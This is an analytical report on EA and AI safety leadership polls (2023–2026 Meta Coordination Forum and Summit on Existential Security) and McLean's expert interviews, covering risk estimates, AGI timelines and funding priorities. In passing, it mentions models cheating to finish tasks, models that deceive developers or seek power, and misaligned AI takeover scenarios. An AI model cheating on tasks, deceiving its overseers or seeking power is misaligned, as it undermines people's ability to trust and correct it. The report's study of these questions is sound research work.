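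### What the experts wanted for AI governance

When the organisers asked what AI governance and strategy needed, respondents suggested more compute governance, rules on auditing, concrete policy proposals, a ban or pause on AGI, and a ban on openly released language models. They also wanted colleagues with technical credentials, strong networks and communication skills. CEA expected respondents to disagree about many of these suggestions. It did not ask anyone to rate them and did not report how many people made each one, so the list shows that at least one expert in the group wanted each item, but not which items had the most support.

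Some of the suggestions depend on different theories of victory. A pause assumes that stopping is possible and desirable, while auditing rules can accompany continued development. Concrete policy proposals would be useful for either, and the request for them fits Muehlhauser's complaint that the field lacked clear goals. One respondent listed "the absence of workable plans" among the things going badly. Others cited the slow pace of Congress, the rapid progress of AI companies and the popularity of open models. Two people wanted measures that would allow more time for technical research. On this view, governance has a supporting role, since a slower pace helps only if researchers use the time well.

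### Governance and technical respondents compared

CEA compared 11 people who worked on governance with 11 who did technical work. Three people were in both groups, so the comparison covered 19 respondents. If CEA included those three in both averages, the reported gap between the averages would be only 8/11, or 73%, of the gap between people who did only governance work and people who did only technical work, because only eight members of each group differed.

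The experts rated how much more or less outreach to various groups they would like to see on the margin, allowing for how hard each group is to reach. CEA asked them to choose "much more" for no more than four groups, so they had to prioritize, which the Rethink Priorities survey had not required.

| Place | Governance respondents | Technical respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information security experts | Information security experts and promising machine-learning PhD students, tied |
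| Second | Current policymakers | (tie for first) |
| Third | Promising machine-learning PhD students and graduate policy students, tied | Current policymakers and machine-learning or computer science academics, tied |

Both groups ranked information security experts first, and both wanted more contact with policymakers. The security result agrees with what Delaney and colleagues later concluded about cybersecurity, and the two findings support each other somewhat because one came from a poll about scarce talent and the other from an analysis of strategies. But a shortage of security experts doesn't prove that security is the most important goal. The field may have recruited few of them because it drew heavily on students of machine learning and philosophy.

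The groups differed more over who should work on AI safety. Governance respondents agreed much more strongly than technical ones that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism (EA). This may be because passing a law requires support from officials and legislators who may never have heard of EA, while a technical researcher can produce a useful result with a few like-minded colleagues. CEA thought there was a reasonable chance that the differences meant little, because each group had so few people.

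### The 2024 talent survey

The following year's forum had a different purpose. In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, CEA's events team said it had chosen guests who could help with the EA brand and funding, which attendees had identified as two of the largest problems. Rethink Priorities ran the poll with CEA and 80,000 Hours, and gave attendees 30 minutes during the event to answer it. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) covers 25 respondents, along with a few answers from other EA organisations.

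Attendees rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8, while philosophical training received only 3.0. Government and policy expertise, management, and media experience were also among the most highly valued skills. Respondents agreed more about policy expertise than about most other skills. Many technical skills received lower ratings.

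The median respondent also thought good outreach to current policymakers was worth five times as much as the same work among undergraduates at leading universities. The multiple was 7.5 for wealthy individuals and 5.5 for sympathetic media. Rethink Priorities warned that the event's focus may have influenced these figures, since CEA had invited some people for their work in fundraising or communications. Policymakers don't fit either specialty as neatly, so the invitations are a weaker explanation for their high score.

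Respondents in 2024 allocated an average of 26.8% of financial resources to AI, with individual answers from about 5% to 45%. This average is close to the figure for 2019 but 20 percentage points below the one for August 2023. A change in wording explains roughly a quarter of the drop. In 2023 respondents decided what the movement's work should be "in service of", so recruiting AI researchers counted towards AI. In 2024 community-building and cause prioritisation had their own shares, of about 10% and 5.5%. Excluding these and scaling the rest to 100% raises AI's share to about 32%.

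Several differences between the polls could help explain the remaining gap of about 15 points. The guests were different, the 2024 question concerned only money, and it offered a longer list of causes, which tends to lower each cause's share. Some leaders may also have changed their minds. Agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale between the two polls, though Rethink Priorities thought the drop could reflect the new guest list.

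Respondents to the 2024 poll wanted the movement to spend, on average, about 12% of its current financial resources in each of the next five years. Without new income, that would leave 40% at the end of the period. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 25% a year, and at the highest rate the money would run out after four years. The average resembles the advice of the experts who had favoured pacing, but it covers every EA cause, and a respondent could favour slow spending on global health and fast spending on AI. Two respondents later wrote that they had felt rushed. One of them especially distrusted the answers about the monetary value of new staff, because people had needed to produce those numbers within minutes.

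### From scarce skills to strategy

A rating of talent needs depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how much the work matters. Operations, the everyday running of an organisation, was the greatest need in 80,000 Hours' 2018 poll. A year later it had lost more mentions than any other skill and had fallen to sixth place. Organisations still needed this work done, but they may have hired enough people to do it. Policy expertise could fall in the same way once the field has hired enough policy staff, even if governing AI has become more important.

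High demand for policy expertise is also weak evidence of which policies people want. Someone who favours a treaty with China needs staff who understand diplomacy and arms control, while someone who supports an American lead needs staff who can draft export controls and government contracts, so both would rate policy expertise highly. The 2024 question also covered the whole movement, including work on pandemics and animal welfare, which needs government expertise too. Demand for engineers who can build chip-monitoring equipment would be stronger evidence, because fewer strategies depend on them.

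The top rating for leadership and strategy could be a sign that the field lacks agreed goals, but it could also reflect ordinary growth. When managers don't know which goals are good, they need people who can choose among them, as Muehlhauser had argued about his own grantmaking. In 2019, respondents describing what held back their organisations repeatedly mentioned a shortage of management capacity, including the ability to train new staff. Even an organisation with a clear plan would have that problem if it hired faster than it could train managers.

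## The 2026 poll at the Summit on Existential Security

Earlier polls of community leaders mainly asked how much of effective altruism's money and labour should go to AI. In February 2026, the organisers of CEA's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees which risks and which kinds of work should get more resources.

According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers picked some of the roughly 160 people at that earlier Summit for their work and for how much they could help other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend lesser-known contacts. It wanted to connect people who work on the risks themselves with people who support such work, rather than to gather those who did the most valuable work. If CEA chose the 2026 guests in a similar way, the organisers' phrase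 "leaders and key thinkers" covers people with very different amounts of influence.

The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. The organisers acknowledged that this consent requirement biases the results, as the guest list does. Someone in a sensitive government job, for instance, might fill in the questionnaire but withhold consent.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote most of the report on the results. The organisers say they checked all the claims by hand and found no errors. Their check is some reason to trust the numbers, but it doesn't show that the wording is apt. For example, the report calls support for more work on human takeover the strongest "consensus" on resources, although 16 of the 59 respondents didn't ask for more.

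### Estimates of risk and timelines

Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so they could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

For timelines, the organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts once people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer uses them yet.

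| Estimate | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034.3 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030.0 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The mean risk is well above the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people answered 70% or more. If those nine had answered 25%, the mean would be at least 6.9 points lower, which is most of the gap.

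Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means, so two people who expect the same future could give very different estimates. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Two others said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human values kept a major influence, even if AI systems were making the decisions.

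Asked when AGI would be 50% likely, 73% of respondents gave a date of 2035 or earlier, and 22% gave 2030 or earlier. Several said they would have chosen earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work. One expected robots to be the limiting factor and would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The median answer of 2033 is about nine years earlier than the date of roughly 2042 that respondents to Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey gave for transformative AI. The two surveys polled different people and used different definitions, so the gap doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changed.

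People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in risk estimates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so on a straight-line fit, someone whose AGI date is one standard deviation later than average would put the risk about 6 points lower (0.25 × 24.2). With only 59 people, chance may explain some of this relationship. The 2100 deadline probably doesn't, because even the latest AGI date anyone gave, 2045, leaves 55 years for a catastrophe.

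### Which risks should get more resources

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to several risks and fields. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", with 0 in the middle, and averaged them. If six of ten people say "more", two say "less" and two want no change, the average is (6 − 2) / 10 = +0.4. The score measures whether people want more or fewer resources for an area and how strongly, but not what share of resources they would give it.

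| Area | Average score | Approximate sum of 59 scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 | 46 |
| Better futures | +0.51 | 30 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | −8 |

The organisers gave a permanent authoritarian state as an example of human takeover. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted "more" or "much more" work on human takeover. The answers summed to 46, with "more" counted as one point, "much more" as two and "less" as minus one. If nobody wanted less work, exactly three of the 43 said "much more". Each answer of "less" would mean one more answer of "much more", so five would bring the number to eight. Support was therefore either broad and mild, or stronger but with some opposition.

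One respondent argued that national security agencies will probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the community can spend less on it. The respondent added that the community can't rely on these agencies to prevent authoritarian risk, because they are a likely source of it. Another respondent thought politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand than other threats.

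"Better futures" means work to make the future go better if humanity avoids catastrophe, for instance by influencing how people use resources beyond the solar system. The category's boundaries are unclear. One respondent counted digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally) as part of it, although the questionnaire listed digital sentience separately.

The organisers' report calls the negative score for misaligned AI "perhaps the most surprising result for this audience". The score was only slightly negative, and four people switching from "less" to "more" would have brought the average to about zero. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

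Since the median date was 2033, at most 29 people expected AGI by 2032 and at least 30 expected it later. Suppose 25 people were in the earlier group and averaged +0.3. Their scores would add up to 7.5, so the other 34 would have to average about −0.46 to bring the total to −8. With these invented figures, the near-zero average would come from two groups that wanted opposite changes.

A person who expects AGI in 2029 may think that alignment researchers need as much help as possible now. Someone who expects it in 2040 may think that the existing researchers have time to make progress and that money would do more good elsewhere. However, the group with later timelines also includes everyone who answered 2033, only seven years after the poll.

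### Growth or a fixed total

A commenter on the organisers' report wasn't surprised by the negative score and guessed that respondents had read the question in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing community and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed total, so that more for one area meant less for another.

Two people could both put human takeover first for new resources, better futures second and misaligned AI third, yet answer differently. One who imagines total resources growing would answer +1 for all three, while one who imagines a fixed total would answer +1, 0 and −1. A reader who saw only the answers would think they disagreed about misaligned AI.

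If everyone at the Summit had shared these priorities and a fraction p had imagined a fixed total, the average for misaligned AI would be (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. That equals −0.14 when p is 0.57. The average for better futures would then be 1 − 0.57 = +0.43.

| | Human takeover | Better futures | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who imagines growth | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person who imagines a fixed total | +1 | 0 | −1 |
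| Average if 57% imagine a fixed total | +1.00 | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Average in the poll | +0.78 | +0.51 | −0.14 |

A group that agreed completely about priorities could have produced averages close to the real ones, but so could many other mixtures of opinion. Complete agreement is also a poor explanation for the split by timelines, unless people who expected AGI later were more likely to imagine a fixed total. The split is therefore better evidence of a real disagreement about misaligned AI than the overall average is.

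Even "less" is ambiguous if the total grows. Suppose the community spends 60 of its 100 units on misaligned AI, and a respondent wants it to spend 75 out of 150 next year. That respondent could reasonably answer "less", because the share would fall from 60% to 50%, or "more", because the amount would rise by a quarter.

The current distribution of resources matters too. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that EA and the AI safety community put between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of human power. If the ratio were 20 to 1, with 100 units going to safety and 5 to preventing power concentration, moving 5 units from the first to the second would cut safety work by 5% and double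 the work on power concentration. Even someone who considers misaligned AI by far the greater danger could support that change.

MacAskill had run a survey of his own at the same Summit that avoided much of this ambiguity. He asked respondents to imagine allocating one highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas, using each rank only once. Respondents couldn't ask for more of everything. He combined the answers with a Borda count, in which an area earns more points the higher a person ranks it. The combined order was:

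1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
5. Risks from biology, such as engineered pandemics
6. AI character, meaning the dispositions that developers give their models
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, a theoretical form of cooperation between agents who can't communicate
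9. Space governance

Human power concentration came first, as in the larger poll, but misaligned AI came second out of nine. The −0.14 is therefore weak evidence that attendees regard misaligned AI as a low priority. MacAskill's survey is also weak evidence, because only 16 people answered and, as he noted, those who chose to were probably not typical of the attendees.

### The choice of sub-fields

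The larger poll also asked which sub-fields it was most important to direct "significantly more resources" to. The 58 respondents could each choose up to three of 14. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations, all of which involve influencing governments, companies or the public. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%.

Nine people probably chose technical research. Nine out of 58 is 15.5%, which would normally round to 16%, but nine out of 59 rounds to the published 15%, so whoever calculated the figure may have used the wrong total. If all 58 people had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each sub-field would have received 12 or 13, so technical research was only a few choices below an even share. Respondents could choose at most three sub-fields, so technical research would have scored zero if everyone had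 ranked it fourth.

Advocacy's high ranking doesn't show what respondents wanted advocates to ask for. One respondent, who would have given "much more" to an AI slowdown, pause or moratorium, thought it should have had its own category among the risks and fields. The respondent agreed that this would be very hard to achieve but considered the alternatives fragile. Both other supporters of a pause and people who only want companies to accept audits may have chosen advocacy or policy, and the percentages don't distinguish between them.

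Another respondent's theory of change was to prepare for a crisis that falls short of an existential catastrophe but alarms people enough to act. For this to work, such a crisis has to happen before a fatal one, people have to attribute it to AI, and a good proposal has to be ready when politicians start looking for one. Advance work can do little about the first condition but can help with the other two. The respondent expected early actions to have a large effect on what followed, which would make preparation worthwhile even if the crisis never comes.

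Some disagreements were about how to do the work. A respondent who rated China–US relations as highly important said the answer depended on who gave the money and how. This person wanted more recruitment of experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought most AI safety fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies. Another respondent saw information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the ways to avoid a takeover.

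### Agreements and disputes in the memos

Attendees wrote memos for one another, and the organisers' report summarises the frequent themes. The summary doesn't give counts, so "broad consensus" might mean most of the memos or only several.

Attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent more than money. If so, it is more realistic to read the resource question as assuming a fixed total of labour. A funder can double a budget within a year, much faster than anyone can double the number of people able to run a new organisation. For the next few years, additional work on human takeover will therefore often take people away from other work. One reader of the report asked which talents were missing, but the summary does not specify them.

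The memo writers also wanted stronger, independent oversight of AI companies and systematic transparency. They considered voluntary safety commitments and current testing practices necessary but insufficient. They proposed crisis plans, exercises about the world after AGI and infrastructure to make society more resilient, because they thought being ready for several futures mattered more than predicting the right one. Several argued that developers are shaping the character of AI systems with little reflection, even though this could have large consequences later.

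The views on human takeover in the memos largely matched the poll results. Attendees thought risks from *aligned* AI might be as important as alignment itself and deserved much more attention. An aligned system could help a small group seize power and keep it. Solving alignment would do nothing to stop this and could even make it easier, since a would-be dictator needs systems that obey.

Attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought the problem could be solvable and that developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Others thought current models are misaligned to a degree that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones. The optimists had good reason to answer "less" on misaligned AI, but the published results don't show whether the people who gave that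 answer were optimists.

A related dispute concerned automated alignment research, in which developers use AI systems to work out how to align more capable ones. Some memos treated this as a viable strategy. Critics asked whether anything in it would advance safety faster than capability. If the same systems speed up both equally, developers reach superintelligence sooner with no better understanding of how to control it.

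### Why human takeover may have risen

Writing in May 2026, Hutchinson thought longtermists had shifted their focus over the previous few years from extinction to dangers such as extreme power concentration, and asked people why. One suggested reason was that alignment looked more promising than some had feared ten years earlier. Models can follow a vague request fairly well, and when they go wrong, they often do so in ways people understand, such as cheating to finish a task. Another suggested reason was that more people now work on alignment, so one more researcher may add less.

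The pace of AI progress was another reason. Progress at a medium speed may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to seize control of AI, but not give governments enough time to adapt. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan, and if that change took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson also cited the state of American politics, including federal opposition to AI safety laws and weaker respect for the separation of powers.

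Hutchinson was less sure that these reasons fully explained the change. The upheaval on OpenAI's board had made AI companies' pursuit of power more vivid, whether or not it was worse than people should have expected. Campaigners also had a reason to emphasise power concentration, because many potential allies find it more plausible than extinction. She worried that she was partly deferring to the general mood. If many Summit attendees did the same, the 43 votes for more work on human takeover are much weaker evidence than 43 independent judgments.

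She also objected to the new priorities because extinction is permanent, whereas most other changes fade over centuries, and even dictators have all died so far. MacAskill replied that AI safety is mostly not about extinction. In most futures where AI disempowers humanity, he expected people to survive and the AI systems to spread through space, so AI safety is mostly about who guides the future. On that view, a misaligned takeover and a human takeover are similar dangers, and it is natural to compare them. One reader questioned his premise, seeing strong arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction.

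### The dispute over guests and memos

The organisers warned that the risk and timeline figures come from people who have chosen to work on existential risk. A commenter added that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those concerned mainly with AI's present harms rarely attend such events. Another commenter distrusted anonymous experts in general.

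Opinions vary far more outside the group. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a poll of 2,778 published researchers, the middle half of respondents' dates for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to a reader's estimate from a graph. The middle half of the Summit's answers covered five years. Full automation is a stricter standard than the Summit's 90% of roles, which may account for some of the difference. In a forecasting tournament cited by the same reader, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. No Summit respondent went below 5%, although their question also included disempowerment and causes other than AI.

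A narrow range of dates doesn't mean that each respondent was confident. All 59 people could name 2033 as their 50% date and still think AGI might take until 2100. Another commenter pointed this out when the reader compared the Summit's range with the very wide personal forecasts of two AI Futures researchers.

The sharpest criticism concerned how the organisers had produced the apparent agreement. The commenter who had raised the two readings of the question wrote that CEA had invited people partly because they held a certain set of views, which the commenter associated with EA and with two workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that group, some of which urged more attention to human takeover, and polled the guests. The commenter argued that presenting the result as agreement among the field's leaders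 made an existing view seem more widely held, and guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

An organiser replied that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk. He confirmed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. But he thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had soon begun ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and those about risks from aligned AI received many. He had started the survey partly because he had heard people disagree about the community's resources, so many guests had probably already thought about the subject. He believed many had answered before engaging with the memos, though he didn't have full data.

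The votes are a weak defence because they came from the same guests whose selection was in dispute. The timing of the answers is a stronger defence. If a third of respondents answered after reading the memos, and the memos raised each of their scores for human takeover by half a point, the overall average would have risen by 0.17, from +0.61 to +0.78. To produce the whole result, the memos would have had to move each of those readers by more than two points on a scale four points wide. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early answers with late ones, but this wouldn't remove the influence of similar arguments that guests had met before the event.

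Another commenter thought the organiser had misunderstood the complaint about selection, because people outside the invited group also care about existential risk. They listed five such groups: people close to MIRI, the movement to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, researchers who study safety as a social and political problem, and people around Anthropic, who tend to be more positive about racing. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared less about headcounts than about whether the strongest critics in each group had been invited, and guessed that the Summit would score in the middle on this. They also objected to the label "AI safety leaders", because a meeting that large mixes a few influential thinkers with many other people.

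The missing groups matter much more for the score on misaligned AI than for the one on human takeover. Suppose the organisers had also polled ten people from MIRI and the pause movement, who all answered "much more" on misaligned AI and wanted no change on human takeover. The average for misaligned AI would have risen from −0.14 to (−8 + 20) / 69 = +0.17. Four such people would have brought it to zero. The average for human takeover would have fallen only from +0.78 to 46 / 69 = +0.67. Even if all ten had wanted less work on human takeover, the average would still have been +0.52.

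## Interviews about what would prevent a catastrophe

Attendees polled at the Summit favoured more advocacy, but they weren't asked how it would prevent a catastrophe. Interviewers can ask people to explain the whole chain of events. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what the field should do about it and what mistakes the field had made. The interviews were semi-structured, with a standard list of questions, but he changed the wording over time and followed up on interesting answers. He asked participants to give their own view of the world and avoid deferring to other people's opinions.

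### Who took part

McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior ones, and chose people he could easily reach. Of the 17 participants, five worked at leading AI companies (three at Google DeepMind and one each at Anthropic and OpenAI) and three at universities. Two worked at FAR AI, the research non-profit that funded the study and employed McLean. The other seven included a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a researcher at Epoch AI and the head of Pause AI's American campaign. Judging by their job descriptions, only about four participants worked mainly on governance, law or campaigning.

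Nobody from MIRI took part; McLean approached several of its staff, but none was available. He called this especially problematic because many participants criticised MIRI. One reader thought the group contained too many technical researchers and too many people from AI companies, Open Philanthropy and the groups it funds. The mix of participants probably affected the answers about strategy. Only three participants wanted to slow AI development, so three more from MIRI, which wants an international halt, could have doubled that number.

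One of the interviews took place in March 2023, four that autumn, and twelve in January and February 2024. McLean wrote up most of them within four months, but took about a year to write up the earliest. He published the results on 22 May 2024. In his *Big Picture AI Safety teaser*, he had expected to interview around 20 experts and probably publish transcripts. The published reports instead give paraphrases and selected quotations, so readers depend on how he grouped the answers.

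His counts are minimums, because participants who never discussed an idea may still have supported it. For example, seven of the 17 participants wanted regulation and two said they weren't enthusiastic about it, so actual support could have been anywhere from seven to 15 people, or 41% to 88%.

### If the field succeeded, what did it do?

To draw out a theory of change, McLean asked participants to imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe. He then asked what the community had done. Participants could give several answers.

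| What the field did | People who raised it | How this would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Found technical solutions | 8 | Developers can detect dangerous behaviour or supervise powerful systems |
| Got regulation passed | 7 | Governments keep models that fail safety tests off the market |
| Changed norms among developers | 3 | Companies decide carefully whether a model is safe to release |
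| Gave warnings about capabilities | 2 | People see the danger coming and prepare |
| Improved society's understanding | 4 | People make better decisions, in ways no one can plan in advance |
| Slowed AI development | 3 | Researchers have time to try more approaches |
| Promoted open-source AI | 1 | A small elite can't keep the benefits for itself |

McLean put norms and warnings under one heading, spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers, which six people raised.

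The technical and policy answers depend on each other. Of the eight people who wanted technical solutions, five mentioned thorough safety tests and four mentioned scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. The most common proposal for regulation was to make companies test new models before deployment. Such a law needs tests that can detect a model that deceives its developers or seeks power, and the tests achieve little if companies can ignore the results. A failed test would also alert people to the danger and give researchers a model to study.

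Holly Elmore, who ran the American Pause AI campaign, wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down the data centres running a dangerous model. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI pointed out in his interview that engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and similar failures, so working out how to shut one down quickly is itself a research problem. Elmore's plan therefore depends on the kind of technical work Cottier wanted, and funding only the legislation could give officials a power they can't use.

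David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, compared AI rules with speed limits, which many drivers break because they don't take them seriously. He expected strong incentives to use AI for more and more purposes, so he thought a law might fail unless people also came to see the restricted uses as wrong. Other interviewees wanted to change norms inside AI companies and make the culture of AI development more like that of nuclear engineering, with a set process for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

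Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy hoped that tests on existing models would reveal a trend towards danger several model generations in advance. Developers could then improve their security and inform the government in time, ideally following a plan they had already written. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind worried that people would ignore warnings. He thought they would reason about AI as they had about early aeroplanes, whose crashes society accepted because flight was so valuable. If he is right, the plan that one Summit respondent described in 2026, to prepare for a crisis that alarms people into action, would work only if people also believed that the next accident could be too large to recover from.

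The answers also depended on which catastrophe the participant had in mind. Seven people accepted the story of a misaligned AI takeover to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She therefore wanted to speed up open-source AI so that everyone could have a system of their own. She accepted that this would increase misuse, but didn't think risks such as terrorism were large enough to outweigh the benefits.

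### Which research would help most

McLean next asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. Six participants chose mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers, though two others spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside, and four wanted more work to help people govern AI. Two wanted ways to keep a dangerous system under control even if its goals are bad.

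Interviewees disagreed about how much interpretability mattered. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered it essential because he thought no other method could completely rule out deception by a model. Neel Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called it "big if true", since networks may turn out to have no structure people can understand. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted more of the effort to go into black-box evaluations. Cotra thought these might provide up to 85% of what was needed, and that interpretability would require breakthroughs that might not arrive in time.

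Much of this dispute depends on how much a partial solution is worth. Suppose 85% of the necessary assurance gives 85% of the benefit, and interpretability is useless unless it provides all of the assurance in time. Then interpretability is the better choice only if it has more than an 85% chance of doing so. But if a single undetected deceptive model could be fatal, partial assurance may be worth little, and interpretability could be the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed.

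On governance, Cottier wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model, the problem Shavit's inspection scheme addresses. Krueger wanted researchers to show policymakers what different measures can achieve. For example, a government that wants to stop AI systems from manipulating people's political beliefs could ban that use, or it might have to control who deploys the systems at all. He also thought outsiders filled the gaps in their knowledge with wildly optimistic assumptions, so he wanted researchers to demonstrate dangerous behaviour and explain how little anyone understands about how these models work internally.

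When asked what might backfire, participants often disagreed that safety work is bad if it also helps developers build more capable systems. Cotra thought such work was worth doing if it greatly improves people's ability to understand and control AI, even if it speeds up progress somewhat. Cottier, like Muehlhauser, worried that regulation could give the lead to less careful countries.

### One participant's mistake and another's plan

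Some of the mistakes participants listed were things that others wanted the field to do.

| Criticism | Competing view |
|---|---|
| Campaigning for a pause is bad (3 people) | The field should slow AI development (3 people) |
| The field is too close to the AI companies (3 people) | The field should spread a safety mindset among developers (6 people) |
| Some voices are too extreme or weird (4 people) | The field is too afraid to say that AI might take over (Krueger) |

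Disagreements about AI companies are the easiest to accommodate. Five participants thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of all three, and their competition may bring AGI sooner and encourage them to cut corners. Daniel Filan, a doctoral researcher at Berkeley, compared this to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. But he also saw a need to balance influence from within the companies with pressure from outside. The two can work together if outside critics make it easier for employees to argue for caution. However, Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, thought the field needed more people who were independent of the companies.

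A pause divides people more deeply, because some think it would make a catastrophe more likely. Belrose argued that researchers would have only weak models on which to test their ideas, that progress might be dangerously abrupt once the pause ended, and that some developers would move to places with looser rules. Hubinger's remark that experiments had become much easier as models became more capable gives some support to her first point. Cottier, by contrast, wanted researchers to have enough time to try many approaches, because he doubted they would soon find a good way to align AI. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind would have preferred slower progress but opposed proposals for a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless fears. So a funder can't assume that everyone who wants slower progress supports a pause. McLean noted that the subject didn't come up in every interview.

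Three participants said the field had neglected policy and the public. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot, said many early members distrusted governments and had too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Elmore suspected that technically minded people had persuaded themselves that the world needed the work they enjoyed. A commenter on McLean's third report, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, defended the early focus on technical work, arguing that the first members had so little political skill that they would probably have failed at policy and might have done harm. Nobody can test that claim now, and the argument would apply less as the field recruited people with political experience.

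A more common complaint, raised by eight participants, was that the field is insular. Two of them thought it had been too quick to dismiss people who study AI's present harms, such as racism and sexism. Gleave pointed out that both groups want more tests, independent audits and safety criteria that a model must meet before release. A broader coalition could make those rules easier to pass, even if its members never agreed about the risk of extinction. Others wanted more contact with universities, where peer review might catch errors that go unnoticed in posts on the field's own websites.

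One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* said the list of mistakes seemed to come from two camps criticising each other. On this reading, one camp wants the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and to stop calling for a pause. The other wants it to be more independent, further from the AI companies and more focused on policy. The reader was guessing, and the published counts don't show which complaints came from the same people.

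### What the conditional question leaves out

A question that assumes success makes people explain how an action changes the outcome, which a funding rating does not. For instance, Belrose's case for open-source AI is easy to follow once she has named inequality as the catastrophe.

Interviewees didn't have to say how likely their story was or what would happen if the plan failed. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, objected that the question could therefore favour reckless gambles, such as a plan to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Such a plan would be a valid answer if it worked one time in a thousand, even though it would almost always fail and backfire. McLean agreed that he should have worded the question differently, but by then he had only one interview left.

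McLean's question can make a harmful plan look better than a safe one because it concerns only the worlds that the field saves. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe in 25 of 100 possible worlds if the field did nothing. A cautious plan would prevent five of those catastrophes and cause none, leaving 20. A gamble would prevent ten but cause 15 in worlds that would have been safe, leaving 30. The gamble would still look twice as good if participants considered only the worlds saved. McLean's next question, which asked whether a research direction could backfire, partly corrects for this, although participants may not apply the warning to their earlier answer.

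The question is also limited to successes due to the AI safety community, which several participants found hard to define. But governments might prevent a catastrophe for their own reasons, or alignment might turn out to be easy. A participant who thinks these are the most likely routes to safety has to describe a less likely one.

A few participants objected to the exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact, another name for theories of change. Ngo explained this view most fully. He wanted good institutions that do good science, and when McLean asked how these would reduce risk, he said he could make up answers but mostly tried not to. He considered it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", often in ways nobody can predict, since the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries.

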